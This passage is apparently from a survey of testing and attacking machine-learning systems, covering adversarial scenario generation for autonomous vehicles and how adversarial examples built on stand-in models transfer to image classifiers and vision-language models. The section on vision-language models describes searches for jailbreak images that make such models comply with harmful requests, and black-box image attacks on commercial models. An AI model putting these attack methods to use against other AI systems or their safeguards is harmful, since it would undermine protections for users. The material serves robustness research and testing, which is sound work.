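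The 2023 tests used a real car on two Michigan test tracks, one urban and one highway, with virtual traffic around it. The university reports that the method cut the miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built the method into an open-source traffic simulator, and their paper, *TeraSim*, puts the speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

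The size of the reduction depends on the test. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used a simpler form of dense reinforcement learning for overtaking and needed 43 to 46 times fewer runs than in natural traffic. The paper addresses a problem that can go unnoticed in the larger figures. The prober has to predict how the target will react to know which manoeuvres are dangerous, and it usually does so with a *stand-in model*, which it can use freely in place of the target.

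When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the target, the estimated crash rate never converged to the true rate. The prober had concentrated on situations dangerous for the stand-in and neglected others dangerous only for the target. In principle, the weights still correct for this, because every natural manoeuvre keeps some chance of occurring. But crashes in the neglected situations stay about as rare as they are on the road, so a short test will probably include none and underestimate the crash rate.

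Yang and colleagues fixed this by mixing three stand-ins, with cautious, normal and aggressive styles, and adjusting the mixture to fit each target. The method then estimated the crash rate correctly for all three targets. However, one target was identical to a stand-in, which the method gave 95% of the weight, so this case was easier than testing an unfamiliar car. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that corrects the stand-in as test results arrive, but a poor initial stand-in can still slow it down.

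### The gap between simulator and road

Even with a perfect stand-in, the estimated crash rate could be wrong, because the weights correct for the prober's bias toward causing failures but rely on the traffic model for the natural probabilities. If real drivers made the sharp cut-in from the earlier example three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate would be 0.003 rather than 0.001. More runs would narrow the estimate's margin of error without correcting this bias.

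The agreement that Feng and colleagues found between hostile and natural traffic is good evidence that the weighting works, but it isn't evidence that the traffic is realistic, because both sets of runs used the same simulator. They built their traffic model from Michigan driving data, keeping only dry, daylight highway driving. Simulated drivers chose their manoeuvres independently and finished every lane change within a second. The roughly 14,000 lane changes in the data had to cover every arrangement of nearby cars, so the simulated aggressive lane changes, which matter most, were probably based on very few examples.

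Aviation has the same problem. Some of the ACAS X near-collisions involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these near-collisions are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator did not include the early alert that real pilots get about nearby traffic.

Liu and Feng accept that errors in simulated driving can make a vehicle appear either safer or more dangerous than it is. One response is to build better traffic models. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, from the same research group, presents a neural network whose simulated city traffic reproduces real crash rates, crash types and severity. Matching crash statistics is a much stronger check than matching ordinary speeds and distances. But a model can match these overall statistics and still misrepresent the particular situations that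 are difficult for a given car. The network also learned from people driving among other people, and its developers acknowledge that drivers may behave differently around an autonomous car.

Sun and colleagues instead add explicit hazards to natural traffic and adjust how often each occurs until the simulated crashes match real statistics. For example, a driver may fail to brake for a car less than 20 metres ahead that is travelling at least 5 metres per second slower. The assumptions are easy to inspect, but the simulator can produce only the kinds of hazard that someone has defined and their consequences.

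Driving a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles removes errors in the simulated car, such as braking too quickly or too slowly. It doesn't make the traffic more realistic, and it can't test whether the car's cameras would have seen real vehicles.

The objection matters less when the tester wants to find faults or compare two systems. Engineers can examine the conflicting messages among three aircraft and fix them without knowing exactly how often they occur. An error in the pilot model affects both ACAS X and TCAS, so it may partly cancel when the two are compared. A crash rate depends directly on the traffic model, so a developer who reports one should also report how it changes when the model changes.

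### Scenarios written by language models

Recorded driving contains few crashes, so researchers have begun using language models to describe dangerous situations. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers systems in which GPT-4 writes the vehicles' paths step by step or turns a written description into a driving simulator script. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) starts from a single crash report and produces thousands of versions that vary the weather, timing and behaviour but remain consistent with the original crash.

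Language models can also write scripts that don't run or that contradict themselves. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) limits the language model to drafting a formal specification, which ordinary software then checks. The software works out which vehicle each condition may move and when the target may start to respond. Without the correct order of events, 41% of the cut-ins turned into collisions with a car that hadn't reacted. Independent checks found that 203 of the 204 scenarios accepted with the correct order were valid. The method produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the available data could represent.

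Machine-learning driving systems failed in these scenarios even when failure was avoidable. The scenarios therefore deal with the problem of unavoidable crashes more directly than adaptive stress testing, which rewards likely failures whether or not the target could have prevented them. But they don't yet adapt to the system under test, so they are closer to a very large fixed test than to a trained prober. They also don't replace the traffic model, because estimating a crash rate requires knowing how often an event happens, and a crash report only shows that it happened once.

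## Building the attack on a stand-in model

Most of the probers described so far learned by making thousands of attempts on the target. A tester can't always do this, because the company that runs the target may limit queries, and failed attempts on a live system may do harm. The tester can instead search for inputs that make a stand-in model fail, then try only those inputs on the target. The road tests used stand-ins to predict how a car would react, but here the whole search takes place on the stand-in.

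The tester chooses or trains a stand-in model for the same task as the target, then uses full access to the stand-in's weights to search for inputs that make it fail. The tester then gives those inputs to the target and counts how many of the failures *transfer*, meaning that the target fails on the same input. The count should leave out inputs that the target got wrong before the tester changed them.

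Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, built attacks on stand-in classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the stand-ins on 5,900 different ones, then altered 1,000 test images to fool each stand-in, without querying the targets. Attacks built on the simpler stand-ins transferred to the targets about as well when those stand-ins had trained on only a fifth of their images.

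The same procedure works on game-playing programs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used a stand-in program trained on the same Atari game as the target to compute slight changes to the screen images the target received. These attacks did less damage than attacks computed on the target itself, and less still when the two programs had learned with different algorithms. Even then, they cut the target's score significantly in most games.

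### A formula for what carries over

A classifier's *loss* is a number that rises as its answer gets worse. To the classifier, an image is a long list of numbers, and the gradient g of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases. If the tester changes the numbers by small amounts δ, then

loss after the change ≈ loss before + δ · g,

where δ · g means multiplying each change by the matching entry of g and adding up the results.

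Suppose the tester may change each number by at most e. The most damaging choice is to raise every number whose gradient is positive by e and lower every number whose gradient is negative by e. The tester can't see the target's gradient, so the signs have to come from the stand-in's gradient, ĝ. The target's loss then rises by about

e × (g · sign(ĝ)).

For an input of three numbers, let the target's gradient be (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and let e be 0.1.

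| Signs of the stand-in's gradient | Calculation | Change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +), the same as the target's | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) | +0.08 |
| (+, −, −) | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1) | +0.06 |
| (−, −, +) | 0.1 × (−0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) | −0.02 |

The last two stand-ins each have one sign wrong. With (+, −, −), the error is in the entry that matters least, and the attack keeps three-quarters of its possible effect. With (−, −, +), the error is in the largest entry, and the attack slightly improves the target's answer.

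A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the model's output. The attack can therefore work even if the stand-in gets many of the gradient's signs wrong. If all the gradient's entries were the same size and the stand-in got 55% of the signs right, the attack would achieve 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% of the best possible gain. That would be enough if the best attack were ten times stronger than it needed to be. An unrelated stand-in would get about half the signs right, so the attack would gain nothing on average.

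Transfer therefore depends on how large the target's gradient is, which sets the best possible gain, and on how well the two gradients agree. If the tester limits the overall length of δ instead of each change, the share of the best gain that carries over is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. These results assume that the loss rises in a nearly straight line, so they become less reliable as the changes get larger.

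### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Demontis and colleagues tested both factors on the handwritten digits and on software that detects malicious Android apps. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier. The simpler versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients also had more similar weaknesses, and attacks transferred better between them.

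The simpler versions also made better stand-ins on average. A complex model's loss has many bumps that depend on the particular examples it learned from, and an attack can get stuck on a bump that the target doesn't have.

Gradients don't explain every successful attack. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has no usable gradient, yet small changes to the digits, computed on other models, often fooled it. In one tree, the team found a decision that depended on whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forests were much harder to fool in the malware test, where the attack could add only a few features to each app and was unlikely to affect every tree.

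Gradient alignment also does not explain why models with different starting weights, trained on different examples, have similar gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this similarity to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same useful but fragile features, and a change that flips those features will fool both models.

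To test this, the researchers took ordinary training images and randomly chose a new class for each. They altered each image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the result looked like a set of mislabelled images, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart.

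A second experiment used a training set built to keep mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on this set produced a much more robust model, even when its architecture differed from the classifier's. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that shared fragile features are one cause of transfer. They don't rule out other causes, and the paper notes that another researcher, Nakkiran, had constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features.

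This explanation is compatible with the one based on gradients, because shared features would give two models similar gradients. An explanation that competes more directly with it is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More overlap made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly.

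Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can account for transfer too, but their experiments measure how vulnerable a network is, not whether its failures carry over to another. They also explain the mislabelled-picture results by suggesting that overlapping features may still be useful, so the mislabelled-picture experiment can't settle which account is right.

### Choosing the stand-in

Many image classifiers start from a *backbone*, a publicly available pretrained network that the developer adapts to a particular task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built 352 classifiers from 21 families of backbones, using four datasets and four adaptation methods. They then tested each classifier against attacks built on other classifiers with the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings.

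Having the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had made the target. One attack used only the backbone, with no stand-in for the target's task, and changed each image until the backbone represented it very differently. This attack did better than a strong method that queried the target, and nearly as well as white-box attacks.

A developer who adapts a public backbone therefore takes on weaknesses that anyone can study in advance. The result also matters for interpreting other work on transfer, because two classifiers that different people trained for different tasks may still share most of their training.

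### How well attacks transfer now

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred methods in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and compared them under the same conditions. They altered 1,000 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. For most methods, the stand-in was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which analyses an image through small overlapping patches. The targets included VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer with a very different architecture. The figures below are the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

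| Type of attack | ResNet-50 (the stand-in) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Many small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Many small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Best method that adjusts the gradient | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| Best method that uses random transformations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Taking many small steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the stand-in but reduced it on both targets. The extra steps fitted the attack to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks didn't share, much as the Go prober became specialised to one version of KataGo. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces this overfitting. The best methods look for changes that still work when the image or the stand-in varies a little.

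In another class of methods, the tester trains a separate network to produce the alterations. This network is the closest equivalent here to a trained prober. The best of these methods fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of images and ViT on 53.5%.

Making a target give one particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. The method with the best overall results on the harder task succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, compared with 95.1% and 63.2% when any wrong answer counted. Four of the five defended targets almost never gave the chosen answer under this attack.

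The benchmark results also cast doubt on some claims of progress. Several newer gradient-based methods had lower average success rates than an older one, as low as 31.4% compared with the older method's 52.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame researchers for unfairly comparing new methods only with weak alternatives. They also recommend saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because rounding the colour values can weaken an attack that seemed to work.

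The benchmark's averages overstate transfer because they include ResNet-50 itself, where nearly every attack succeeds. The success rate also counts images that the target would have misclassified anyway. One defended network misclassified about 40% of images even under attacks that hardly transferred to the transformers, and most of that is probably its ordinary error rate.

### What several stand-ins add

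A tester can also attack several stand-ins at once, looking for a change that causes errors in all of them. In the three-number example, suppose the stand-ins have the signs (+, −, −), (−, −, +) and (+, +, +). Attacks built on each one separately would change the target's loss by 0.06, −0.02 and 0.04. Taking the majority sign for each number gives (+, −, +), which achieves the full 0.08. The errors cancelled out because each stand-in had the wrong sign for a different number, but an error shared by all three would have remained.

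The benchmark's results on four transformers allow a rough comparison, because every stand-in was a convolutional network.

| Stand-ins and method | Average success on four transformers |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone, with momentum | 23% |
| Four networks, weighted equally | 54% |
| Four networks, best adaptive weighting | 55% |
| Four networks, with many sampled variants of them | 71% |
| ResNet-50 alone, best gradient method | 82% |
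| ResNet-50 alone, best method with random transformations | 95% |

Using four stand-ins instead of one more than doubled the success rate of a simple attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues' figures barely support their conclusion that adjusting the weight of each stand-in works better than weighting them equally. Of the four methods they cite, one did about a point better than equal weighting on the transformers, two did slightly worse and one did 15 points worse. Sampling more variants helped much more than adjusting the weights.

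A better search on one stand-in helped most. The random transformations seem to work much like extra stand-ins, since both make the search less likely to rely on one network's peculiarities. The benchmark didn't combine the best search methods with several stand-ins, so it doesn't show how much extra stand-ins would add. Attacks built on four equally weighted stand-ins and aimed at one particular wrong answer succeeded less than 1% of the time on each transformer.

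### Predicting whether one failure will transfer

A tester can't tell from a high average success rate which altered images will fool the target. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) studied this with one stand-in and 100 targets that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They made 100 altered versions of each of 100 small photographs. On average, an altered photograph fooled 36% of the targets, and 23% of the targets gave the same wrong answer as the stand-in. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the figures were 8% and 2%.

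They then repeated the photograph test with a second stand-in, again differing only in its starting weights. The two stand-ins led to the same result in 80% of cases, but mostly because neither attack had transferred. When they left out images that fooled no target whichever stand-in was used to alter them, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% when the target also had to give the same wrong answer as the stand-in. An attacker who knew everything about the target except its weights would therefore have had little idea which images would work.

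Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is a much smaller threat than researchers had assumed, at least from attackers who can't risk failing. For example, someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system wouldn't accept a 20% chance of detection. But their search stayed near the point where the stand-in's answer changes, and Demontis and colleagues note that attacks that fool a stand-in with high confidence tend to transfer better. When an attack fools VGG-16 on 98.8% of images, someone can predict success every time and almost always be right. Prediction is still hard when success rates are moderate, as they are for most attacks that aim at a particular answer.

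The problem is also less serious for a tester than for an attacker, because a tester can usually try each image on the target and lose little if one fails.

Similarity between the models also does not reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. When Katzir and Elovici tried the altered digits on random forests, the average success rate was 74%, compared with 8% on neural networks almost identical to the stand-in. This is probably because the forests were much easier to fool, as the decision that depended on one faint pixel suggests. Images that transferred well to the forests often did not transfer well to the networks (the correlation was 0.24).

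### Where image attacks stop transferring

Vision-language models take images and text and reply in text. Many join an image encoder to a language model through a *connector*, a small network that turns the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) searched for images that would make such models comply with harmful requests. The study used more than 40 models and had another language model score how harmful and helpful the replies were.

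The search always succeeded on the model it attacked, but the images had little or no effect on any other. Attacking eight models at once was about as easy as attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group. Sharing an image encoder or a language model between the stand-in and the target made no difference, whereas with the image classifiers a shared backbone was enough for the attack to transfer.

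Attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. When models started from the same weights and some had simply trained on extra data, an image built on one raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. Further training steadily weakened the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored 87.5% there, but only about 40% on the same model after three passes, where the score without an attack was about 30%. Attacking eight near-copies together transferred strongly to a ninth, unless the ninth's connector had been trained separately first, but a tester will rarely have eight near-copies of a company's private model.

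In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its *representations*, the internal numbers it computes from the input. Two models can give the same answer to every input but represent the inputs differently.

Suppose one network turns an input into two internal numbers, (a, b), and outputs a. Another stores them in the opposite order, (b, a), and also outputs a. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first internal number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

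Suppose the first network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation and w its output weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix, so the two networks compute the same function. But adding δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), which is usually different. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, only about √(2/(πH)) as large in size. With 1,000 dimensions, that is 2.5%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

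The experimental results broadly match the theory. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, attacks on the pixels transferred well, but attacks on internal layers mostly didn't. Attacks on the internal representations of language models rarely transferred between independently developed models, but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model. For any two of those versions, the average cosine between their representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models. A second measure of similarity, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 even for some independent pairs. The theory predicts that attacks can fail to transfer even between models this similar, because a rotation is enough to stop them.

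These results don't immediately explain why image attacks fail to transfer between vision-language models, since an image is an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal state, because each connector translates it differently. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations just after the connector. When they skipped the connector and attacked the representations it passes to the language model, the attacks transferred. This is good evidence that the connector is responsible, but the proof doesn't cover this case because two vision-language models don't compute the same function of an image. The study covers only models with a separate connector, not those that process images and text together from the start.

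Text attacks on vision-language models can transfer, but unevenly. Gupta and colleagues built them on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The same attack could succeed every time on one target and never on another, and attacks tended to work better on targets that shared a language model with the stand-ins. The review by Wang, Ge and colleagues describes a method that alters image and text together and transfers to unfamiliar vision-language models. The failures Schaeffer and colleagues found are therefore evidence about attacks through the image alone, and a tester who tried only image attacks could badly overestimate how well a model resists attacks built on a stand-in.

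## When the two systems share no training domain

Most of the stand-ins described so far had learned the same task as their targets, often from similar data. A tester may not have that option, because a company can keep its training data secret, and its model may do a task that no public model does. Several papers report attacks that transfer between unrelated domains, with success rates as high as 99%, but the highest rates come from systems that had much in common. If rates that high held for systems with nothing in common, a tester could probe a model while knowing almost nothing about it.

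### What "no shared domain" can mean

If the target is a classifier that names bird species, a prober trained on paintings has seen different *images*. A prober trained to tell car models apart also has different *labels*, and one trained to outline objects instead of naming them also has a different *task*. Any of these probers may still share the target's *pretraining*. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* that developers now start by default from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The two systems differ most when they take different *types of input*, as when a system that reads and writes text probes a robot that acts on readings from its joints.

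Systems that are separate on one of these counts may still overlap completely on the others. Attacks that go through a stand-in are especially easy to misjudge because they involve three systems. The prober learns from the stand-in's reactions, so if the stand-in has learned the target's domain, the prober can pick up a lot about that domain even if every image it receives comes from somewhere else.

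### Paintings, X-rays and the 99% result

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. Their prober is a network that takes any image and returns a slightly altered copy. A frozen classifier, the stand-in, scores both versions, and training adjusts the prober to push the two sets of scores apart. Earlier methods used only the scores for the altered image. This one trains the prober to increase

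cross-entropy(scores for the altered image − scores for the original, original class),

where cross-entropy is a standard measure of a classifier's error. The new objective helped. With paintings as training images and the network ResNet-152 as the stand-in, it raised the share of photographs on which the prober fooled another network, DenseNet-121, from 66.5% to 75.2%. A photograph counts as fooling the target if the target's answer changes.

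The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to about 99% for probers trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images, with each colour value changed by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The rates near 99% come from tests in which the stand-in had been trained on ImageNet. For example, a prober trained on paintings with VGG-16 as its stand-in fooled VGG-19 on 99.0% of ImageNet photographs. The prober had never received a photograph, but it had practised against a network trained, like the target, to sort ImageNet photographs into the same 1,000 classes. Training the prober on ImageNet photographs instead of paintings raised the rate only to 99.4%. Changing the target mattered far more, since the painting-trained prober fooled ResNet-152, whose design is less like VGG-16's, on only 47.9% of photographs.

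Naseer and colleagues also ran a harder test, with a stand-in that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Together with their other results, it gives a rough idea of how much each kind of separation weakens the attack. The figures below are for changes of at most 10.

| Prober's training images | Stand-in | VGG-19 fooled | DenseNet-121 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | 85.9% | 75.2% |
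| Paintings | Chest X-ray classifier | 47.1% | 29.0% |
| Chest X-rays | Chest X-ray classifier | 40.8% | 20.5% |
| None (random noise) | None | 23.6% | 17.1% |

Replacing the ImageNet stand-in with one trained on paintings lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on VGG-19 and 46 on DenseNet-121. Replacing the paintings with X-rays lowered it by only another 6 and 9 points. The comparison is imperfect because the two stand-ins also differ in architecture. But the X-ray classifier has the same architecture as the DenseNet-121 target, which should have helped the attack on that target if it had any effect. Most of the attack's success therefore seems to have depended on the stand-in having learned the target's domain.

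Random noise, shown in the last row of the table, needs no prober or stand-in, yet it changed DenseNet-121's answer almost as often as the X-ray prober did. The results for ResNet-50 were similar, at 22.0% for the prober and 18.1% for noise. The prober did much better than noise only on VGG-19.

The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of about 88% for X-ray training, which is hard to reconcile with these figures until one looks at the size of the changes. The 88% is the result on VGG-19 when each colour value may change by up to 32, an eighth of the full range. (The conclusion names VGG-16, but the matching result is for VGG-19.)

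| Largest change | VGG-19: prober / noise | ResNet-50: prober / noise | DenseNet-121: prober / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.8% / 23.6% | 22.0% / 18.1% | 20.5% / 17.1% |
| 16 | 62.1% / 33.8% | 34.5% / 25.8% | 31.8% / 23.3% |
| 32 | 88.1% / 61.1% | 62.2% / 47.2% | 59.5% / 39.9% |

At a limit of 32, noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61% of photographs. Even if the X-ray prober succeeded on all of those, it must also have succeeded on another 27% of the full set, which is 69% of the photographs on which noise failed. The same calculation for ResNet-50 at the smaller limit of 10 gives only 5%. These are minimum figures, but they suggest that the prober had a real effect at 32 and a very small one at 10 on two of the three targets.

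Noise may also be too easy a comparison. An untrained regular texture could plausibly do more damage than random specks, so comparing the prober with such a texture would better show how much the prober had learned.

### Where the X-ray classifier started

Even the X-ray stand-in probably shared a training domain with its targets. Naseer and colleagues identify it as CheXNet, which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) describe in *CheXNet*. The published method starts with a DenseNet-121 already trained on ImageNet, then trains all of its weights on X-rays. It also rescales every X-ray using the average and spread of ImageNet's colour values. If the stand-in was built this way, it had trained on the same photographs as its targets before it trained on any X-rays.

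Further training on X-rays may have erased much of this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training steadily weakened transfer between vision-language models with a common starting point. But some may remain, so the prober's 17-point lead over noise on VGG-19 can't be attributed to a weakness that all image classifiers share. A cleaner test would use an X-ray classifier trained from random weights. In a separate experiment, Naseer and colleagues divided ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained networks on them from scratch. This removes shared labels and weights, but both sets still contain the same kind of photograph.

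### Attacks that start from ImageNet

A tester who knows nothing about the target can also work in the opposite direction, using ImageNet to attack classifiers trained on other data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) do this in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. The final layer of their stand-in scores ImageNet's classes, which are of little use against a classifier of house numbers, so they train the prober to disrupt a middle layer, whose features are more likely to be useful for other tasks. Training makes that layer's outputs for the original and altered images point in directions as different as possible. One version also shifts and rescales the colour values at random to prepare for unfamiliar datasets.

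This version had very uneven effects in tests on classifiers for seven other datasets, with VGG-16 as the stand-in and changes of at most 10.

| Target's dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 93.8% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 74.3% | 20.8% |
| STL-10 (larger pictures, 10 classes) | 77.6% | 67.6% |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 88.0% |
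| Birds, cars and aircraft (average of nine classifiers) | 90.9% | 43.2% |

Visual similarity between two datasets is evidently a poor guide to how well an attack will carry over from one to the other. The small effect on house numbers fits the idea that distant domains are harder to attack, but the STL-10 classifier also lost only 10 points, even though STL-10's pictures of animals and vehicles are much closer to ImageNet's than house numbers are.

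The bird, car and aircraft classifiers may themselves have started from ImageNet weights, as networks with standard designs such as ResNet-50 usually do. If so, the attack stayed within a domain that the stand-in and the targets had both learned, and the change of labels came later. That would also help explain a result that Zhang and colleagues call surprising. For a photograph of a car, the average of an ImageNet network's middle-layer features resembled the same average from a classifier trained on cars. Two networks that had both learned ImageNet could be expected to show this similarity.

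Shared pretraining can't be the whole explanation, however, because the nine classifiers differed so much. The three built on ResNet-50 kept an average accuracy of 21%, while the six built on SENet154 or SE-ResNet101 kept 54%. Those two designs may be harder to disrupt.

Nakka and Alahi (2025) report in *NAT* that attacks of this type change surprisingly little inside the stand-in. One earlier prober left about 83% of the 512 channels in the attacked layer largely unaffected. The channels it disrupted most all responded to circular textures, and it put nearly the same circular pattern on every image. Nakka and Alahi instead trained a separate prober for each channel. They trained all 512 briefly on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, selected the 40 that worked best against a second ImageNet classifier, and then trained those 40 fully.

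With one attempt per image, Nakka and Alahi's method reduced the average accuracy of nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers from 90.8% to 40.9%. The best earlier method they compared reduced it to 44.1%. Here too, the prober's images, the stand-in and the model used to choose among the probers all came from ImageNet. All nine targets were relatives of ResNet, which Nakka and Alahi acknowledge may bias the results. With 40 attempts per image, choosing the probers with an ImageNet ResNet instead of a DenseNet reduced the targets' average accuracy from 13.6% to 9.5%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the aircraft classifiers, so it is weak evidence that a shared model family matters.

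### Choosing the wrong answer in an unknown domain

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer has a harder task, because a stand-in trained on ImageNet has no output for "Boeing 737" or "house number 4". In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) argue that earlier methods avoided this problem by accident. Those methods trained the prober on foreign images, but against a classifier that had already learned the supposedly unknown dataset. They call this data leakage and include the targeted attacks by Naseer and colleagues among their examples. The same overlap produced the 99% result.

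Their own prober learns from 200 ImageNet classes, with an ImageNet model as a stand-in for the target. It receives a picture of a class instead of the class's name, and alters the original image so that the stand-in's middle layer responds to the altered image as it would to the picture. The prober therefore trains without the target's data, but its user still needs a picture from the target's domain and has to know what the picture shows.

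With changes of up to 16, the prober produced the requested digit on 19.3% of house numbers. Since there are ten digits, scrambling the answers at random would get about 10%. Two rival methods got 9.9% and 2.0%. The paper's conclusion gives an improvement of "up to 17.26%" for attacks across domains, which matches the gap between the prober's 19.26% and the weaker rival's 2.00%. The prober's gain over chance was about 9 points.

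The results on finely divided classes are lower but more impressive. With 196 car models, chance is about 0.5%, and the prober reached 18.7% on one classifier. It reached 12.8% on birds, with 200 species. On STL-10, it reached 6.7% with the stand-in that did best on house numbers, while one rival reached 10.2%. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers are also the most likely to have started from ImageNet, so the attack worked best where hidden overlap is most plausible.

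| Attack | Prober's images | Stand-in learned | Target learned | Known or likely overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues, 99% result | Paintings or comics | ImageNet | ImageNet | Images, labels and task |
| Naseer and colleagues, X-ray test | Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays, probably after ImageNet | ImageNet | Probably pretraining |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | Seven other datasets | Possibly pretraining |
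| Nakka and Alahi | ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds, cars, aircraft | Possibly pretraining |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 200 ImageNet classes | ImageNet | Seven other datasets | Possibly pretraining; a picture of the requested class |

Two systems can also share a training domain when they come from different developers and one of the models is secret. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) alter one picture so that a vision-language model mistakes it for another. They build the attack on a group of stand-in models and then try it on commercial ones, where it succeeded on 61% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those models learned from, but large collections of captioned pictures are the standard training material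 for both the stand-ins and the targets. The attack did far better on the newest commercial models than the X-ray prober did on ResNet-50, an old and much-studied network, probably because the stand-ins had much more in common with their targets.

### When knowledge transfers, do attacks?

If overlap helps an attack, measuring the overlap directly would be useful. Liang and colleagues propose a link with *knowledge transfer*, the practice of reusing a model for a new task. In their version, the developer freezes a source model and adds one layer that can only rescale, mix and shift its outputs. Training that layer on the target's task gives a score for how useful the source model's knowledge is for that task.

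They measure the transfer of attacks in two ways. One is a ratio:

α₁ = effect on the target of an attack built on the source / effect of the best attack of the same size on the target.

α₁ is 1 if the attack from the source does as much damage as an attack designed for the target. The other measure, α₂, also runs from 0 to 1. It compares how the direction of each model's output change varies from one input to the next.

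Liang and colleagues use an example to show why α₁ isn't enough. The target computes x², and the source computes x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. Pushing x away from zero is the most damaging change for both, so every attack transfers and α₁ is 1. But for inputs between −1 and 1, rescaling and shifting can't turn the source into the target, because the two functions agree on one side of zero and are opposite on the other, so α₂ is 0. For inputs between 0 and 2, the functions are identical, both measures are 1, and the source's knowledge transfers perfectly.

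The general proof has three steps:

- If attacks transfer well in both senses, a simple layer can make the source's gradients match the target's.
- If the gradients match, the outputs nearly match too.
- If the outputs match those of an accurate target model, the source's knowledge is useful for the target's task.

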